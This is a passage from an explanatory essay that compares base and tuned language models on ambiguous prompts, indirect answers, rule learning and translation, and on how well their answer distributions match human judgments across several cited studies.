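Text-davinci-002's success on AmbiBench surprised Tamkin and colleagues, because OpenAI described the model as trained to follow instructions, not to work out a task from examples. They suspected that its training data had included some ambiguous prompts. To see whether training on such prompts could produce this success, they fine-tuned davinci on 272 prompts from four AmbiBench tasks and tested it on 240 prompts from the other two. They did this three times, each time testing davinci on a different pair of features left out of its fine-tuning.

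After training on prompts in which both features of a pair varied but only one determined the letter, davinci did as well as text-davinci-002 on all three held-out pairs, and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. The researchers also trained davinci on control prompts in which only one feature varied. For instance, the sentences might vary between animals and people but mention only indoor places. This produced no improvement, so the gain came from practice at ruling out a competing feature rather than from familiarity with the format or the odd sentences.

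OpenAI didn't release text-davinci-002's training data, but its researchers had reported that some of it combined instructions with a few examples. Tamkin and colleagues infer that some of these examples may have been ambiguous, and that text-davinci-002 learned from them. This is plausible, but the experiment shows only that ambiguous examples would be enough, not that OpenAI's data contained them. The 272 prompts also had the same structure as the test, while any ambiguous examples in OpenAI's data would have been scattered among very different tasks. The explanation also doesn't easily explain why feedback training lowered curie's accuracy. Curie may have been too small to benefit, which Tamkin and colleagues could have checked by fine-tuning it on the same 272 prompts.

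The gain in accuracy on the designated task doesn't make davinci more like people. People had scored about as well as two base models, Jumbo and curie, whereas davinci outscored text-davinci-002 after training, which moved it further from human accuracy. The training prompts also designated each feature in a pair equally often, so they didn't steer davinci toward a human default such as negation.

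### A chat model that learned fewer rules

Tuning doesn't always raise accuracy. Loo and colleagues included the base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 70B in their test of rules for "wudsy" shapes.

| | All rules, whole list | All rules, last quarter | Propositional rules, last quarter | Relational rules, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77.4% | 83.5% | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 73.4% | 79.4% | 91.6% | 74.0% |
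| Llama 2 70B, chat | 68.1% | 71.6% | 82.9% | 66.6% |

The base version was closer to people's accuracy in every column. Unusable answers can't explain the difference, because there were very few and Loo and colleagues left them out. The format might explain it, since the chat version received the shapes as turns in a conversation and the base version received them as continuous text. The much smaller Llama 2 7B, another base model, scored 76.0% over the whole list, 2.6 points above the 70B version, so a difference of 5.3 points between two models may not mean much. These accuracies also don't show whether the chat version made the same mistakes as people.

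Results on indirect answers point the other way. In one exchange from *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022), Esther asks Juan to a party on Friday and he replies, "I have to work". The model had to judge whether such replies meant yes or no. For most models, the researchers compared the probabilities of the same text ending in "yes" and in "no", so the model didn't have to produce either word. On average, people agreed with the dataset's answer on 86.2% of 600 such exchanges. Some of their errors came from exchanges with more than one reasonable interpretation.

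The best-controlled comparison is between two models from the company Cohere, each with 52 billion parameters. According to Ruis and colleagues, they differ only in tuning.

| Examples in the prompt | Cohere base model | Cohere tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 60.2% |
| One | 63.0% | 72.8% |
| Five | 65.1% | 75.4% |

Without examples, the two models scored almost equally poorly. A single example raised the tuned model's accuracy by 12.6 points, which is more than it could have gained by learning about indirect answers in general from one exchange. Its accuracy didn't fall when the researchers gave the examples random labels, so the examples had evidently helped it with the yes-or-no format. A test without examples would have missed most of the benefit of tuning.

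The kind of tuning also mattered. T0 and Flan-T5 had trained on data with a single instruction for each dataset. Given five examples, they scored 47.0% and 61.7%, no better than good base models. Cohere's tuned model and OpenAI's, which scored highest, had trained on data where each example had its own instruction. GPT-4 reached 86.5% when it reasoned step by step, so the gap between the best models and people on this test closed years ago.

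Indirect answers may favour tuned models more than the wudsy rules do. Most people agree on what Juan means, and working out what someone means is much of an assistant's job. An assistant rarely needs to track dozens of arbitrary labels.

### One Chinese phrase, two translations

Accuracy can't show whether tuning makes a model more likely to settle on one reading. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked base and tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to translate ambiguous phrases into English, 50 times each. The model has to choose a reading of the phrase, although the task itself isn't ambiguous. The table gives the results for two phrases. The percentages don't always add up to 100 because some translations were poor or had another meaning.

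| Reading | Qwen3 8B, base | Qwen3 8B, tuned | Qwen3 14B, base | Qwen3 14B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat that protects its owner | 36% | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| Protect the owner's cat | 46% | 0% | 86% | 100% |
| A fully enclosed package | 62% | 100% | 24% | 96% |
| All the sealed packages | 26% | 0% | 70% | 4% |

Tuning can strengthen a model's default reading of a phrase or replace it. The tuned models almost always chose the same reading of a phrase, but it was not always the one the base version had preferred. For example, the 14B base model usually wrote about all the sealed packages, while its tuned version nearly always wrote about a fully enclosed one.

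Two annotators checked whether Mo and colleagues' sentences were ambiguous, but nobody recorded how often Chinese readers choose each meaning. Tuning made the 8B model's reading more like people's if nearly all readers think of a cat that protects its owner, but less so if readers are evenly split. The two tuned models always gave opposite readings of that phrase, so at most one of them can match the majority of readers.

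The researchers measured variety across the whole dataset with semantic entropy, which is 0 when all 50 translations mean the same thing and rises as their meanings vary more. Tuning lowered it from 1.53 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5 7B. However, much of the base models' variety was unrelated to ambiguity. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 1.61 on ambiguous sentences and 1.31 on similar sentences with only one meaning.

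Tuned models produce far fewer readings than base models, but they may be about as sensitive to whether a sentence is ambiguous. Mo and colleagues conclude that base models capture the ambiguity better, because the difference in semantic entropy between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences is larger for them. However, the difference is often proportionally larger in tuned models. Ambiguity raised the semantic entropy of Qwen3 8B's translations by 23% in the base version (from 1.07 to 1.32) and by 33% in the tuned version (from 0.31 to 0.41). On the researchers' new dataset, the proportional increase was larger after tuning in four of the five matched pairs.

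*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a similar narrowing with ordinary questions. The base and tuned versions of Qwen3 14B answered each of 200 questions ten times, and the average number of different answers per question fell from 9.26 in the base version to 3.58 in the tuned one. The researchers grouped answers by the word pairs they shared, so two wordings of the same answer could count as different, and some of the narrowing may be in style rather than meaning. The study included no human answers for comparison.

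### Closer to the majority, further from the spread

The mathematics of training on ratings helps explain the narrowing. In a common method, a reward score stands for how much raters like an answer, and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, cite the result that training of this kind aims for:

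new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets the strength of the penalty. With two possible answers, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(difference in reward ÷ β). Suppose a base model gives one answer 60% of the time and the other 40%, a ratio of 1.5. If raters prefer the first answer and its reward is higher by 2β, the new ratio is 1.5 × e² ≈ 11.1, so the tuned model gives the first answer about 92% of the time.

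Whether this makes the model more like people depends on how much people agree with each other. Suppose the model gives the same probabilities on two questions and favors the first answer on both. Most people also prefer the first answer, but by 98 to 2 on one question and by 70 to 30 on the other. The model's probabilities can then match the split among people on at most one of the two questions.

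| | Base model (60 / 40) | Tuned model (92 / 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the majority answer | 60% | 92% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence from people who split 98 to 2 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Match with a random person, if people split 70 to 30 | 54% | 67% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence from people who split 70 to 30 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

On the first question, tuning brings the model closer to people by every measure. On the second, the tuned model agrees more often with the majority, and even with a randomly chosen person, but its spread of answers is further from the human one. Raters might instead prefer the minority answer, and with the same difference in reward, the model would then give the majority answer only 17% of the time, a reversal like the one for the sealed packages.

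Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in human data with *SimBench*, a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of surveys and experiments, covering questions such as whether to divert a runaway train. A model scores 100 if it reproduces the spread of human answers and 0 if it comes no closer than an even split over the options. They compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. On questions where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions tuning lowered the score.

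The two effects cancelled out at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means that everyone gives the same answer and 1 means that all options are equally popular. For a two-option question, this is a split of about 76 to 24. The 70 to 30 split on the hiker sentence would fall just inside the range where tuning hurts on average. But the hiker sentence isn't a survey question, and Hu and colleagues averaged over groups of questions, so single items could behave differently.

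Tuning improved large models' scores overall on this benchmark, raising Qwen2.5 72B from 13.3 to 27.6, for instance. It tended to lower smaller models' scores, and the tuned 7B version of OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored −21.4, much worse than an even split. A statistical analysis separated the average effect into a gain of about 6.5 points, probably from following instructions better, and a loss of about 1.7 points from less varied answers.

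### One decision or many rounds

Shapira and colleagues ran the largest comparison of matched base and tuned models, with 120 pairs. They measured how well each model's probabilities predicted 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The researchers argue that tuning teaches models what people approve of, whereas people in these games also bluff and retaliate.

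The result reversed when there were no earlier rounds. Tuned models did better in 57 of 71 comparisons on games with a single decision, and in 62 of 90 on choices between two lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, but not in later rounds.

An ambiguous prompt usually calls for a single decision, so the reversal may be more relevant to default readings than the main result. It suggests that tuning could help a model predict how people read a prompt they haven't seen before. But the players knew the rules of these games, while someone reading an ambiguous prompt has to guess the task.

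The counts are also weaker evidence than they seem. Qwen models account for 97 of the 235 comparisons, and related models are likely to succeed and fail together. The measure was a correlation, so, as with R² on the wudsy shapes, a model can score well without matching the spread of human answers.

Smaller studies found different effects of tuning. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), tuned models matched people's judgments of which things are similar significantly better than untuned ones. *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025) looked at the order of phrases in a sentence, where people tend to move longer phrases, and found that tuned models consistently correlated less with people than their base versions. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) had models judge whether the ordinary meaning of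 a term covers a particular case. Tuning made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer mostly "not covered" and a 70-billion-parameter one mostly "covered", so it can't have moved both towards the same human answers.

### Differences that have nothing to do with interpretation

Differences between davinci and text-davinci-002 may have causes other than tuning, such as size or earlier training data. Comparing base and tuned versions of models with downloadable weights, such as Qwen and Llama, largely solves this problem. The same comparison generally isn't possible for the strongest commercial models, because their makers don't release the base versions.

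Base models may also fail because of the answer format, as Jumbo and others did on AmbiBench. Shapira and colleagues avoided this problem by ending each prompt with the start of a structured answer, `{"decision": "`, and measuring the probabilities of the permitted words. Base models then put about 90% of their probability on those words. With looser endings, the share fell below 10%, too little to show which answer a model was most likely to give.

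A tuned model may depend on its chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from its own. Shapira and colleagues checked this by testing both versions with plain text and then both with the chat template. The base models still won about five comparisons for every one they lost in either format, so the template can't account for their lead, although the lead was nearly ten to one when each version used its usual format. Loo and colleagues didn't run such a check on the two versions of Llama 2, so the template could still explain some of the chat version's lower accuracy.

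Researchers may also obtain answers from base and tuned models in different ways. Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities but asked tuned models to write out percentages, because tuned models did better that way. The written percentages measure how well a tuned model can describe the spread of human answers, not whether its own answers vary in the same way. A tuned model could state that 70% of people would go by location and then go by location every time. Tuning would have looked less helpful if the researchers had used the tuned models' own probabilities.

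A tuned model may also tend to say yes. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) tested whether models could use context to answer questions such as whether a fake watch is a watch. When the context called for a "no", the base version of Llama 3 70B was right 93% of the time and the tuned version 61%. When it called for a "yes", the figures were 75% and 93%. The researchers suggest that tuning may have made the model more inclined to agree. This tendency could be mistaken for a default reading of an ambiguous prompt unless the test items were balanced between "yes" and "no" answers.

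A fair test on ambiguous prompts is now relatively easy to set up. Researchers would give the uninformative AmbiBench prompts to a larger human sample and to several downloadable pairs of base and feedback-trained models. They would present the prompts to each model in plain text and in the chat template, and record the probabilities it assigns to X and Y in each format. The prompts contain two labelled examples, which should help base models follow the format without settling which feature to use.

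### Training on what people write

Some kinds of tuning bring the spread of a model's answers closer to people's. Loo and colleagues made Gemma 7B's answers about wudsy shapes much more like people's by tuning it on people's answers, mistakes included. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) applied a similar idea to ordinary written responses. The researchers took models that were already tuned and trained them further, either to imitate human responses or only to prefer a human response to one of their own.

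Training the models to imitate people made their responses harder to tell from human ones. It also brought the responses' average length and their variation on each question closer to those of human responses in all four evaluations. Training on preferences had smaller or less consistent effects, even though people wrote every preferred response. A model can learn to favour human responses without learning how often people give each one.

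Training a model to imitate people also has drawbacks. Hu and colleagues tested Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that its developers had tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur matched people better than the base model did, and it kept more of the base model's ability to reproduce divided opinions than the ordinary instruction-tuned version did. But it scored only 8.5 overall, compared with 16.6 for the instruction-tuned version, which did much better on questions where people agree.
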